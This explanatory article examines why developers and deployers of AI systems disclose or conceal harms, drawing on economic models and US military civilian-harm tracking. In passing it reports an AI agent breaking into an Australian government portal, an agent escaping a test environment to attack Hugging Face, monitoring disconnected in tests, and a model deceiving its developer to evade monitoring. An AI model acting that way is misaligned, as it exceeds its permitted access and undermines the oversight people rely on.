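# Incentives to disclose or conceal harms caused by deployed AI systems

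## What disclosing an AI harm involves

When an AI system hurts someone or does something nobody authorized, the organization behind it usually learns first and holds most of the records. It can tell the people affected, tell an authority, wait, play the matter down or stay silent. Researchers study what leads organizations to do each of these, and which rules would make disclosure easier than concealment. Much of the evidence comes from older fields in which the party that caused the harm also keeps the records, including aviation, medicine and war.

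Disclosure can take months. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, but the email sat unread for about 36 hours. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, fourteen weeks after it happened, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also said there was no evidence so far that the breach had affected any individual.

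### The terms

A developer is an organization that builds an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that uses it on or for other people. One company can be both, but a bank that screens loan applicants with a model it bought is only a deployer.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or to an unauthorized act. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that have caused harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's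 AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way. Under California's SB 53, an event must in most cases involve death, injury or catastrophe to count, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

These differences matter because the definition of an incident affects what organizations monitor and report, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the Medicare breach, officials knew of no injured person and no leaked patient record, so a company using a definition based on harm could honestly conclude that nothing reportable had happened. Unauthorized acts therefore count as incidents here.

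Counting incidents is a harder problem, and Sidhu and colleagues leave it open. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to ten thousand people, a company could defensibly report one incident or ten thousand. A company that reports one will look much safer than a company that reports ten thousand.

Three more words describe what the organization does afterwards. A report is an account of an incident sent to an authority or other designated recipient, whether or not anyone publishes it. Disclosure is broader and means telling anyone outside the organization, such as a victim, a regulator, another company, or the public. Acknowledgment is a statement by the responsible organization, to those harmed or in public, that its system or operation caused the harm. The US Department of Defense's 2023 instruction on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17*, distinguishes acknowledgment from expressing condolences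 and from helping with the damage. A company can likewise express sympathy to a family, and even send money, without conceding that its product caused the harm. It can also file a full and truthful report with a regulator while the victim learns nothing.

### From event to remedy

Remedying a harm takes five steps. Someone has to notice the harm, and someone has to trace it to the AI system. The organization then has to decide what to do, tell someone, and compensate the person or repair what went wrong. Each step depends on the one before it, so many harms can go unremedied even if each step usually succeeds. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of harms would reach a remedy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

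An AI harm can go undisclosed without anyone lying about it. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, built on a model licensed from a developer. The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can safely take two medicines together, and the combination puts her in hospital for three days.

The hospital records a drug interaction. The pharmacy's dashboard tracks response times and customer ratings, and she had rated the chatbot highly because it answered at once. So far nobody has noticed an AI harm. Real monitoring also misses problems, even when engineers are watching. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. Injuries in someone's kitchen are probably harder for a company to detect than those faults in its own service, and it may learn of them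 only if the injured person speaks up.

Suppose she does complain. The pharmacy deletes chat logs after thirty days to protect privacy, and the developer has since updated the model. When staff enter her question, they get the correct answer, so they truthfully reply that they could not reproduce the problem. Large companies can also have trouble tracing a harm to its source. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of US state attorneys general, says OpenAI did not know that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the letter, OpenAI worked out that its products were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI.

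Suppose the log survives and the complaint reaches a quality manager, who files it under "accuracy" with forty other wrong answers. A company lawyer says the cause is unclear because the chatbot's disclaimer told customers to check with a pharmacist, and suggests waiting for more facts. This is ordinary legal advice, but it postpones the decision about disclosure indefinitely. Since no one has decided against disclosure, no one has to defend that choice.

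Even if the pharmacy decides to disclose the harm, its disclosure may reach nobody. Its message to the developer goes through a support form into a queue. The medicines regulator's form has boxes for drugs and devices but none for chatbots. The logs do not record names, so the pharmacy cannot write to the other customers who got the same answer.

The developer remedies the error by correcting the model and closing the ticket, and the pharmacy refunds the price of the medicine. Nobody at either company has a budget to cover three days in hospital, or is responsible for finding one.

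A law against false statements would not have applied to any of this. An organization can miss harms innocently, but it also chooses how hard to look for them. Managers decide in advance how long to keep logs, how many people read complaints, and how much evidence they need before calling something an incident. A company that expects trouble from what it might find has a reason to put little effort into monitoring. It is very difficult for outsiders to distinguish poor monitoring from deliberate ignorance.

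### Who needs to hear

The harmed person needs to know that an AI system played a part and what to do next, such as stopping a medication, changing a password or contesting a refusal. Speed and plain language matter more to her than a finished analysis of causes. She also needs a name and address to send a claim to.

A regulator wants facts it can check and compare across companies, such as the system version, the date, the number of people affected, the severity of the harm, and the evidence the company has kept. An incomplete first notice is still useful if a fuller one follows.

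Other companies may be running the same model or one with the same flaw. A disclosure helps them if it describes the technical cause in enough detail for them to search for it in their own systems. They have little use for the victim's name or a finding of blame, and they can learn as much from a near miss as from an injury.

The public can't do much with any single technical report. Customers, voters and journalists need a count they can trust from year to year, with enough detail about each case for outsiders to check it against what they know. The Pentagon's 2023 instruction is a good model. It told the military's regional commands to publish reports at least quarterly, give each incident a tracking number, and briefly explain why they had rejected any allegations. Families could use these reports to check whether their cases were listed.

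These needs conflict. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems seldom pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. For example, people won't voluntarily report directly to a regulator if they expect to be fined. To manage this conflict, the Department of Defense instructed its commands to send data and lessons from their investigations to a central office for civilian protection, but to leave out findings about individual accountability.

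A company can also inform one audience and assume it has finished disclosing the harm. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency described a "security vulnerability", set out what its model had done on the server and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The email was adequate for a security engineer, but it was a poor way to tell a government that a foreign company's software had broken into one of its systems, and Albanese's complaint about the mailbox was fair.

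### What the military record offers

Armed forces have faced the choice between disclosing and concealing harm for much longer than AI companies, and the United States in particular has left extensive records. The closest similarity is that the organization that may have caused the harm also holds the evidence. After an airstrike, the military has the video, the flight records and the targeting file. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and Columbia Law School reviewed 228 US investigations of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. They report in Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* that investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent of the incidents and visited the site in 16 percent. Many inquiries relied only on the military's own records and personnel.

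Whoever holds the evidence also decides what to count and what to keep. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but its count excluded airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database.

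Victims of airstrikes have little access to courts and often cannot tell which country's aircraft hit them. Rahat Gul, an Afghan whose son died in a US strike on a gathering of pine nut farmers, told a newspaper, "We wouldn't even know where and how to file an official complaint." The comparison with AI is weaker here, because someone harmed by an AI system can usually sue in principle. But she has to know that an AI system was involved, she needs logs that the company holds, and her loss may be too small to interest a lawyer.

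Finally, the harm is spread across many events, most of them little known. Daniel Mahanty, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, writes of thousands of US assessments and investigations, many of which the public never noticed. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, found that commanders typically treated each investigation separately and made little use of earlier ones. A defect in a widely used model likewise harms users one at a time, and a company that handles each complaint separately may never see the pattern.

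Most of this record concerns the years before 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm that year. The 2023 instruction is therefore evidence of what a military once committed to, but a poor guide to current practice.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is legal. Courts mostly refuse claims over harm done in battle, a protection lawyers call combat immunity. Larry Lewis, an analyst working with the US Joint Staff, wrote in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that a state that uses force consistently with the law of war is not liable for the civilians it harms. An admission therefore costs a military little or nothing in damages, so a military that denies a strike must usually have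 another reason.

Companies have no such protection. Both what they acknowledge and what they only write down can be used as evidence against them. In their letter to OpenAI, the attorneys general listed earlier warning signs, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and concluded that the company had been "on notice of the risks". Any near miss that a company records could be used in the same way. Findings about why militaries conceal harm therefore probably understate how much liability affects a company's decision to disclose.

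Governments can keep information secret more easily than companies can. The 2023 instruction let commanders withhold or delay publication to protect classified information, to keep adversaries from recognizing tactics, and to avoid amplifying disinformation. Companies also have secrets, including trade secrets, customer data and unfixed security flaws, but they can't classify them, and a judge can order a company to hand over documents that a government might be able to withhold.

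Militaries also have an enemy who benefits when they admit harm. Armed Forces Journal's *Insurgents in Afghanistan have mastered media manipulation* quotes a US intelligence report on the Taliban's methods in 2007, which described a strategy of seizing on any perceived civilian casualties until the Afghan president pressed the coalition into pausing operations. The same threat can also be a reason for candor. According to Space War's *Afghan civilian toll hurts US*, Robert Gates, then defense secretary, told Congress that the military had to acknowledge mistakes early to get ahead of the story. The closest equivalent to an enemy in the AI case is an attacker who would exploit an unrepaired flaw. That risk justifies withholding technical details until the flaw is fixed, but it is a weak reason to hide from a victim that the event happened.

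An AI developer may also not know that an incident has occurred, whereas an air force knows when it has dropped a bomb, even if it doesn't know whom the bomb killed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that review, it might not have known there was anything to disclose.

Unlike civilians under an air campaign, a company's customers and investors can leave. A company that discloses a harm may lose contracts or see its shares fall, while a competitor that says nothing about the same defect looks safer. But customers and investors may punish the company more if they learn of the harm later from someone else. Their influence can therefore favor silence or disclosure, depending on how likely the harm is to come out anyway.

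## When reporting costs less than concealing

That likelihood is one of four quantities a company can weigh when it decides whether to disclose a harm. Call it p, the detection probability, which is the chance that a harm the company does not report comes to light anyway. D is the total cost of reporting, including damages, fines, lost customers and staff time. L is the liability the company faces if it stays silent and the harm comes out, and F is the added penalty for having concealed it. Silence costs L + F with probability p and nothing otherwise, so a company that wants to keep its average costs down reports when

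D < p(L + F)

Suppose a lender discovers that its AI model has wrongly refused loans to several thousand people. Reporting this would cost it $10 million. If it says nothing, there is a one in five chance that someone else uncovers the refusals, and it would then owe the same $10 million. Without a penalty for concealment, silence costs an average of 0.2 × 10 = $2 million, so the lender saves $8 million by keeping quiet. (All the figures below are in millions of dollars.)

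A legislature could add a penalty F for concealment, but 0.2 × (10 + F) would exceed 10 only if the penalty were above 40, four times the liability. It could instead bring the cost of reporting below 2, the expected cost of concealing without a penalty. Better detection helps only in combination with a penalty, because even if exposure were certain, the lender would pay 10 either way and have no reason to come forward.

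| Chance that an unreported harm comes out | Penalty needed, if D = L = 10 |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 190 |
| 10% | more than 90 |
| 20% | more than 40 |
| 50% | more than 10 |
| 80% | more than 2.5 |

A company rarely knows p, the probability of exposure, precisely. The chance that any one refused applicant traces the refusal to a faulty model may be tiny, but there are thousands of applicants. If fifty people each had an independent 2 percent chance of discovering the fault, the chance that at least one would discover it is about 64 percent. A manager who considers each complaint separately could easily underestimate the risk of exposure.

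The lender can also wait and report only when exposure looks close. If it could always see exposure coming, it would never pay the penalty for concealment, so waiting would cost an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 however large that penalty was. A penalty for concealment therefore has to cover late reports too, or it will mostly encourage companies to prepare a report and hold it until exposure looks close.

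### A discount for reporting

Reducing the penalty for people who report harm they caused need not weaken deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, people choose whether to do something that benefits them and harms others. An authority examines a random share p of the population and imposes a fine s on anyone it catches. People go ahead when their benefit is at least ps, the expected fine.

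The authority then offers a lower fine, r, to anyone who confesses. People confess if r is no more than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, causing harm costs the same on average as before, so the same people do it. But now they all confess, and the authority saves the expense of examining them. For example, if the lender faced a total of 50 for a concealed harm, r would be 0.2 × 50 = 10.

This discount preserves existing deterrence, even if it was too weak. If the lender would be charged only 10 for a concealed harm that is discovered, it will report the harm when doing so reduces the charge to 2. But it then pays 2 for a harm of 10, which is what it could have expected to pay before the discount. A discount can produce both reports and care only if the sanction for concealment is large.

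The discount should also shrink with time. It equals s(1 − p), so with a sanction of 50 it is 40 when the chance of exposure is 20 percent, and 10 once a journalist has most of the story and the chance has risen to 80 percent. Kaplow and Shavell likewise argue that suspects should get a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one later. A shrinking discount removes much of the gain from waiting.

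Many people who could confess don't. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that discounts are often too small, that some people underestimate the sanction or their chance of facing it, and that others don't know what they have done. Some also know that their chance of exposure is unusually low. This last reason probably matters most for AI companies, because a developer holds the logs and can often tell which incidents left traces that outsiders might find. A discount designed for a 20 percent chance of exposure will not attract a developer that knows its chance is 2 percent.

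The savings may also be smaller than they look. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) points out that an authority must still be able to catch companies that don't report, even if every company currently does. Without that capacity, p falls and the discount no longer gets companies to report.

Sanctions in Kaplow and Shavell's model are payments that deter but do not compensate victims, whereas much of what a real company pays after reporting a harm is damages. If a law cut the lender's damages from 10 to 2 to encourage reporting, the refused applicants would share 2 for a loss of 10. On average they would do no worse than under concealment, which gives them a one in five chance of receiving 10, but anyone who could have proved the full claim would lose most of it. Reducing only the fine avoids this problem, but it gives a legislature less to offer, because a company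 that mainly fears damages and lost customers gains little from a smaller fine.

### The choice not to look

So far the lender has known about the harm, but it could also choose not to find out. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its model is wrongly refusing people, and an audit that would settle the question costs 0.5. If it runs the audit and reports whatever it finds, it pays an average of 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.5. If it doesn't run the audit, it pays only when the harm both exists and comes out, an average of 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6. The penalty for concealment doesn't apply, because the lender didn't know about the harm.

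A tougher penalty for concealment gives the lender even more reason not to look. Without it, a lender that looked and concealed what it found would pay an average of 1.1, compared with 0.6 if it had not looked. Once the penalty passes 40, the lender's cheapest option after looking is to report, which costs 3.5. Not looking still costs 0.6, so its advantage grows from 0.5 to 2.9.

A penalty for not auditing could reverse the lender's choice. If the lender pays it only when the harm comes out, not auditing costs 0.3 × 0.2 × (10 + the penalty), which exceeds 3.5 only if the penalty is above about 48. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that an audit always finds the harm and does nothing to prevent it.

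If the audit comes early enough for the lender to fix the model for 4 before it refuses anyone, auditing costs an average of 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7, and a penalty above about 18 is enough to make the lender audit. An imperfect audit also lowers the penalty needed, but it does so by finding less to report. An audit that prevents no harm and misses half of all faults costs the lender an average of only 2.3. With a penalty of 30, the lender would buy this audit and avoid the thorough one. A duty to audit therefore achieves little unless someone also checks the audit's quality.

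Liability can make companies want to learn about the risks they create. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the finding of *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) that a company under this rule acquires the right amount of information and takes the right amount of care. The information is valuable because the company can use it to decide which precautions are worth buying. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, so the result depends on how courts define carelessness, especially whether it includes failing to investigate.

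Shavell's result fits the lender if exposure is certain. Ignorance then costs 0.3 × 10 = 3, and investigating in time to fix the model costs 1.7, so the lender investigates even without a special penalty. If the chance of exposure is one in five, ignorance is cheaper again. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that in Shavell's model, investigating does not change a company's chance of having to pay. In practice it often does, because an investigation produces documents and witnesses.

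The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the review, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should not measure their own emissions.

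Pfaff and Sanchirico trace the problem to two gaps between what is good for the company and what is good for everyone. Some faults cost more to fix than the harm they do, so finding them only raises the company's chance of a fine. For faults that are worth fixing, the company compares the cost of repair with the fine it would expect on average if it had never looked, which is smaller than the harm. They propose fining companies more if they did not investigate. If investigating raises the chance of detection from 15 to 30 percent, a harm of 10 calls for a fine of about 67 for a company that did not look and 33 for one that did, so that each expects to pay 10 on average.

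A regulator can rarely tell how thoroughly a company investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on clues. In their example, the regulator finds a revealing internal document in 70 percent of the cases where it catches a company that had investigated, and in 20 percent of the cases where the company had not. For a harm of 10, the average fine is 10 for both companies if the regulator charges 80 when it finds no such document and a sixth of that, about 13, when it finds one. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the averages equal 10 only if it is four-thirds.)

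A prosecutor would probably struggle to defend that in public. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI did the opposite and used its earlier warning signs as evidence against it. The proposal also conflicts with a penalty for concealment, since the memo is the best proof that the company knew. A simpler version charges 10 for a harm the company reports and 50 for any other harm that comes out, whether or not the company knew about it. The lender would then expect to pay 3 for ignorance and 1.7 for looking and fixing the model. But some companies would pay 50 for harms they could not reasonably have found. Pfaff and Sanchirico also worry that companies would confess to minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones.

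Insurance can further reduce a company's incentive to investigate its risks. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, an uninformed company can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. A company that investigates may learn that its activity is dangerous and that its costs will be higher. A risk-averse company may therefore turn down information even when it is free. Insurers restore some of the incentive to investigate when they raise premiums after a bad year.

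This arithmetic leaves out the ordinary reasons to look for faults. Engineers want the product to work, and large customers may insist on tests. OpenAI did carry out the review that found the Medicare breach. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest where a fault hurts people without making the product look worse to those who pay for it, as when a system wrongly refuses loan applicants.

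### What outsiders can infer from silence

Customers alone might be able to get companies to disclose harms by assuming the worst about any company that says nothing. Suppose five companies sell chatbots that caused 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious harms per million users last year. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, 2. The companies with 0 and 1 gain by publishing. The average among the remaining three is 3, so the company with 2 publishes too. The average of the last two is 3.5, so the company with 3 publishes, and everyone can work out the figure for the last one.

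Economists call it unraveling when staying silent damages a company as much as admitting a harm, so that it gains nothing by concealing. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) give the classic versions of the argument. If unraveling worked for AI harms, nobody would need a law on disclosure.

The unraveling argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company knows its own record, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye argued in 1985. The example changes if there are five more chatbot companies that never counted their harms and whose true figures also average 2. Customers can't tell these companies from ones hiding a bad count. If the companies with 3 and 4 stay silent, the seven silent companies average (5 × 2 + 3 + 4) / 7, or about 2.4. The company with 2 still publishes, but the company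 with 3 now looks better by saying nothing, so the unraveling stops. Companies with bad counts can hide among those that never counted, which then look somewhat worse than they are.

This seems to describe AI companies today. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and that outsiders lack information on several subjects, including the effects of models after release. A customer who hears nothing about a chatbot's harms cannot tell whether the company found none, found many or never checked.

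*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows how requiring companies to disclose what they know can discourage them from testing their products. In its model, companies pay to learn how risky their products are, and buyers draw sensible conclusions from what they hear. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can publish good results and hide bad ones, which limits what it can lose by testing. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so fewer companies test.

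The chatbot companies illustrate the difference. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that counts its harms will look to customers like a 0, 1, 2, 2.4 or 2.4, which averages about 1.6. A company that doesn't count looks like a 2.4, so counting improves a company's expected reputation. Under mandatory disclosure, customers would assume that a company that hadn't counted was average, a 2. A company that counted would also look like a 2 on average, so counting would no longer improve its expected reputation, though it might still help the company set its prices.

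Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much a duty to disclose discourages testing and how much buyers gain from seeing bad results. They found no simple condition that separates the two cases. Their result is a reason to be careful with a duty that covers only what a company already knows. It is a weaker objection to combining disclosure with a duty to look for harms, since Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could control testing perfectly.

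Real testing rules are much cruder than that. US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. A rule requiring AI companies to count certain harms would have similar gaps. Even so, customers would know that every company had a figure for the harms the rule covered, and they would again be suspicious of a company that didn't disclose its figure.

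Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, because buyers who know the company will compensate them for any harm don't need to know the risk. If buyers can take precautions, the company even has a reason to publish bad news, because careful customers cost it less. But this depends on victims actually receiving compensation, and a refused loan applicant who never learns that a model was at fault gets none under any liability rule.

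### When other companies benefit from the report

A report can be worth more to other companies than it costs the company that makes it. Suppose twenty lenders license the same model and each has one incident a year. Reporting an incident costs a lender 10, while staying silent costs it 2 on average. Each report saves every other lender 1 by letting it correct the flaw early. If all twenty report, each gains 19 from the others' reports and ends up 9 ahead. If none reports, each ends up 2 behind. But a lender that stays silent while the others report still gains 19 and ends up 17 ahead. Each lender therefore has a reason to stay silent even though it wants the others to report, which is known as the free-rider problem.

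Polinsky and Shavell avoid the problem by giving each company in their model a different product. Many AI companies, however, build on the same underlying models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 80 percent of deployments rely on just three model providers, so one flaw can reach a very large number of deployers. Companies can also free-ride on the search itself. If nineteen other lenders might pay for the audit, the twentieth can wait for their results.

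A group of companies could share reports only with members that contribute their own, but a member could qualify by reporting trivial incidents and keep the expensive ones to itself. Insurers are in a better position because one that covers all twenty lenders saves money whenever one lender's report prevents a claim against another. It therefore has a reason to demand reports and pass on their lessons. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice and, by their account, helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. But insurers face the same problem among themselves, since each would prefer to use its competitors' data without sharing its own.

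### Who decides for the company

An engineer, an executive or a board decides whether to report a harm, and each bears only part of the cost, but the formula treats the company as one person with one set of costs. Pfaff and Sanchirico deliberately treat the firm as a unit, and contrast their approach with that of the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, who study how to get companies to monitor their own employees.

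An engineer who finds that her own change to the lender's model caused the refusals may lose a promotion if she reports it, and she receives none of the money the lender saves by avoiding a penalty for concealment. She may therefore keep quiet even when the lender would want to know. A compliance officer who signed the audit and fears that her employer will blame her later may instead want to report a harm that the company would find cheaper to hide. Anyone who knows about a harm might reveal it, which gives a company that plans to stay silent another reason to keep its investigations small.

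Executives can leave before a concealed harm is exposed. Suppose the 20 percent chance of exposure is spread evenly over ten years and the lender's chief executive expects to stay for three. The chance that the harm is exposed while she is in charge is only 6 percent. If she reports it now, the fall in profits will reduce her bonus. If she conceals it, a successor will probably have to deal with it if it is exposed. Board members also risk little personally. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had to pay anything themselves.

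Shareholders bear the company's losses only up to the value of their shares. Kaplow and Shavell cap the sanction in their model at the offender's wealth for a similar reason. If the lender were a start-up worth 30, its owners would lose at most 30, even if a penalty brought the total to 50. With a one in five chance of exposure, their expected loss from concealing would be 6, while reporting would still cost 10. No fine on the company, however large, would make reporting cheaper for them unless the chance of exposure rose above one in three.

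## How militaries record civilian harm

Like a chief executive about to leave, a commander on a short tour has little reason to look for old harms. Some armed forces have therefore given the job to a standing office. A harm-tracking unit collects and assesses allegations and records of harm, then passes lessons on to the people who run operations. The system used by the US-led coalition against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria is the best documented, because a journalist sued for its files.

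### One allegation from Mosul

On 20 April 2015, the coalition bombed an electricity substation in the Aden district of East Mosul. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, told the coalition that the bombing had killed dozens of people who were trying to rescue others. The file on this allegation is one of more than 1,300 that the journalist Azmat Khan obtained from the Pentagon. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) uses these files to reconstruct how the coalition handled allegations about airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018.

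The coalition accepted allegations of civilian casualties from anyone, including aid groups, journalists, social media users and its own units, which could report themselves if they noticed possible casualties in their footage. Most of the allegations in the files came from Airwars, and few came from the forces that dropped the bombs.

An assessment officer first searched the strike logs for a bombing at about the reported time and place, and most allegations did not pass this step. The coalition found no record of a strike in the area for more than half of the allegations it rejected, and it rejected about another quarter because they lacked detail, such as a specific location or a date range of 48 hours.

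The accuracy of this search depended on the logs, and one officer warned that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". In one case, the file described a target 11 kilometers north of Raqqa, but the coordinates the military gave Airwars pointed to a field more than 100 kilometers southeast of the city. A family could report the correct address and still be told by the coalition that nobody had bombed it.

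The Mosul allegation passed the search because the logs listed three strikes on the substation. The officer then checked imagery and the military's own reports of the strikes. In most cases that reached this stage, the main evidence was aerial video. Crews record it to check whether they hit the enemy, and it often lasts only seconds or minutes, so it ends before survivors climb out or rescuers arrive. It also can't show anyone under a collapsed roof. In another Mosul case, an officer who had only a few seconds of footage was about to reject the allegation. After several more requests, he obtained the rest, which showed civilians caught in the blast.

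An eyewitness to the substation bombing said that the third bomb fell a quarter of an hour after the second and did not explode, which contradicted the military's records. The officer wrote that the strikes had possibly harmed civilians. But the coalition accepted an allegation only if it was more likely than not to be true, and the officer decided that, because of the discrepancy, this one did not meet that standard. In July 2017, the coalition announced that there was "insufficient evidence" of harm. Khan visited the site and found that at least 18 civilians had died and more than a dozen had been hurt. In June 2018, more than three years after the bombing, the coalition acknowledged 18 deaths but no injuries.

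### The standard of proof

"More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for deciding what to tell one family, but it can produce a badly wrong total when used to count harm. Suppose an officer receives 100 allegations, each with a 40 percent chance of being true. An officer who applies the standard correctly rejects all 100 and reports no harm, although about 40 are probably true. The coalition used the label "non-credible" both for uncertain allegations and for those it had good reason to think false. A military could get closer to the real total by publishing a range or by listing the two groups separately.

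The result also depends on whom missing evidence counts against. The coalition held the evidence, but gaps in it counted against the person making the allegation. Airwars's report of strikes on a firehouse and a bakery in Tabqa, Syria, failed partly because the military had no footage of one strike and only two minutes of smoky footage of the other. When an officer found three strikes near the site of another alleged bombing in Syria but no video or chat logs for any of them, he closed the case. The coalition publicly cited insufficient information, without mentioning that the gaps were in its own records. The pharmacy that had deleted its chat logs treated its customer in much the same way.

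Even visible casualties might not be counted as civilian harm. In one assessment, the officer noted that if the strike had injured or killed anyone, there was too little information to tell whether the victims were civilians or fighters.

The people who carried out a strike often also assessed it. One special operations unit dismissed an allegation near Raqqa in a single paragraph, writing that it had reviewed its strikes and found "no evidence of possible civilian casualties". The unit gave no details of the footage, and Hathaway and Khan found no sign that anyone asked for more.

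When the coalition accepted an allegation, the file was likely to cover whether the strike had complied with the law and the rules of engagement, whether anyone should face discipline, and whether the family should receive money. The officer could also add lessons or recommend a full investigation. But just under 12 percent of the accepted incidents led to a full investigation, and only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. The files had no standard boxes for causes, so an analyst who wanted to know how often crews had mistaken civilians for fighters would have had to read them one by one.

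One of those mistakes involved a compound near Raqqa where operators thought white bags contained ammonium nitrate, a bomb ingredient. They hit a truck leaving the compound and took the appearance of the blast as proof that the truck was carrying explosives. Reviewers later decided that the compound was probably a cotton gin, and that a nearby building had distorted the blast. The case seems excellent for teaching, but the reviewers advised against a full investigation because it would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned".

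### What two audits found

In all those files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which officials visited the site and another in which they interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses. Both rates are far below those in the review by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, where investigators visited the site in 16 percent of incidents.

Hathaway and Khan studied assessments, the quick first check of an allegation, while the earlier review studied the formal investigations that only a few allegations reach. Of the roughly 215 accepted incidents, 12 percent were investigated, which is about 25 investigations, or 2 percent of all the files. If investigators visited the site in 16 percent of those investigations, they would have made about four visits for 1,300 allegations. The earlier review also covered years when the United States had large ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan,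 which made many sites easier to reach.

The true number of visits may be somewhat higher than the files show, because the files are incomplete. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Khan that it couldn't find many of the full investigations. She checked 130 records listed in a court index and found that 68 were incomplete or missing. These gaps are a serious weakness in a system meant to help commanders learn from past strikes.

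Khan, reporting for the *New York Times*, checked the coalition's assessments by visiting the sites of sixty incidents it had accepted and about three dozen it had rejected or not yet assessed. She verified nearly twice as many casualties as the coalition had acknowledged. That ratio may not hold everywhere, because she could locate the exact point of impact and interview survivors in only 35 cases, and strikes with many survivors are easier to trace.

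The military attributed 4 percent of accepted incidents to mistaking civilians for fighters, but Khan found this was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents at the sites she visited. The military recorded dead or injured children in 27 percent of accepted incidents, while Khan found them in 62 percent of her sample. A commander who relied on the assessments would therefore underestimate both the harm and one of its main causes. A former senior military official told Khan that "inside the military, you would almost never know" about such errors, because nobody went back to ask.

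### Does tracking reduce harm?

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008, after a series of airstrikes angered the Afghan government. The cell collected reports from different units at headquarters. In 2011, a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team replaced it, whose broader job included studying the causes of casualties and recommending changes in tactics.

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008 and 440 in 2010, a drop of 47 percent, while the number of foreign troops roughly doubled. Deaths from airstrikes fell faster, from 552 to 171.

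It is unclear how much the tracking cell contributed to this drop. In 2008 and 2009, the force's commanders also restricted airstrikes and firing on houses, and those orders could have saved many lives without any tracking. The steep fall in deaths from airstrikes fits that explanation well. The cell probably helped commanders see that they needed the restrictions and whether units were following them. The mitigation team played no part in the drop by 2010, because it didn't exist yet.

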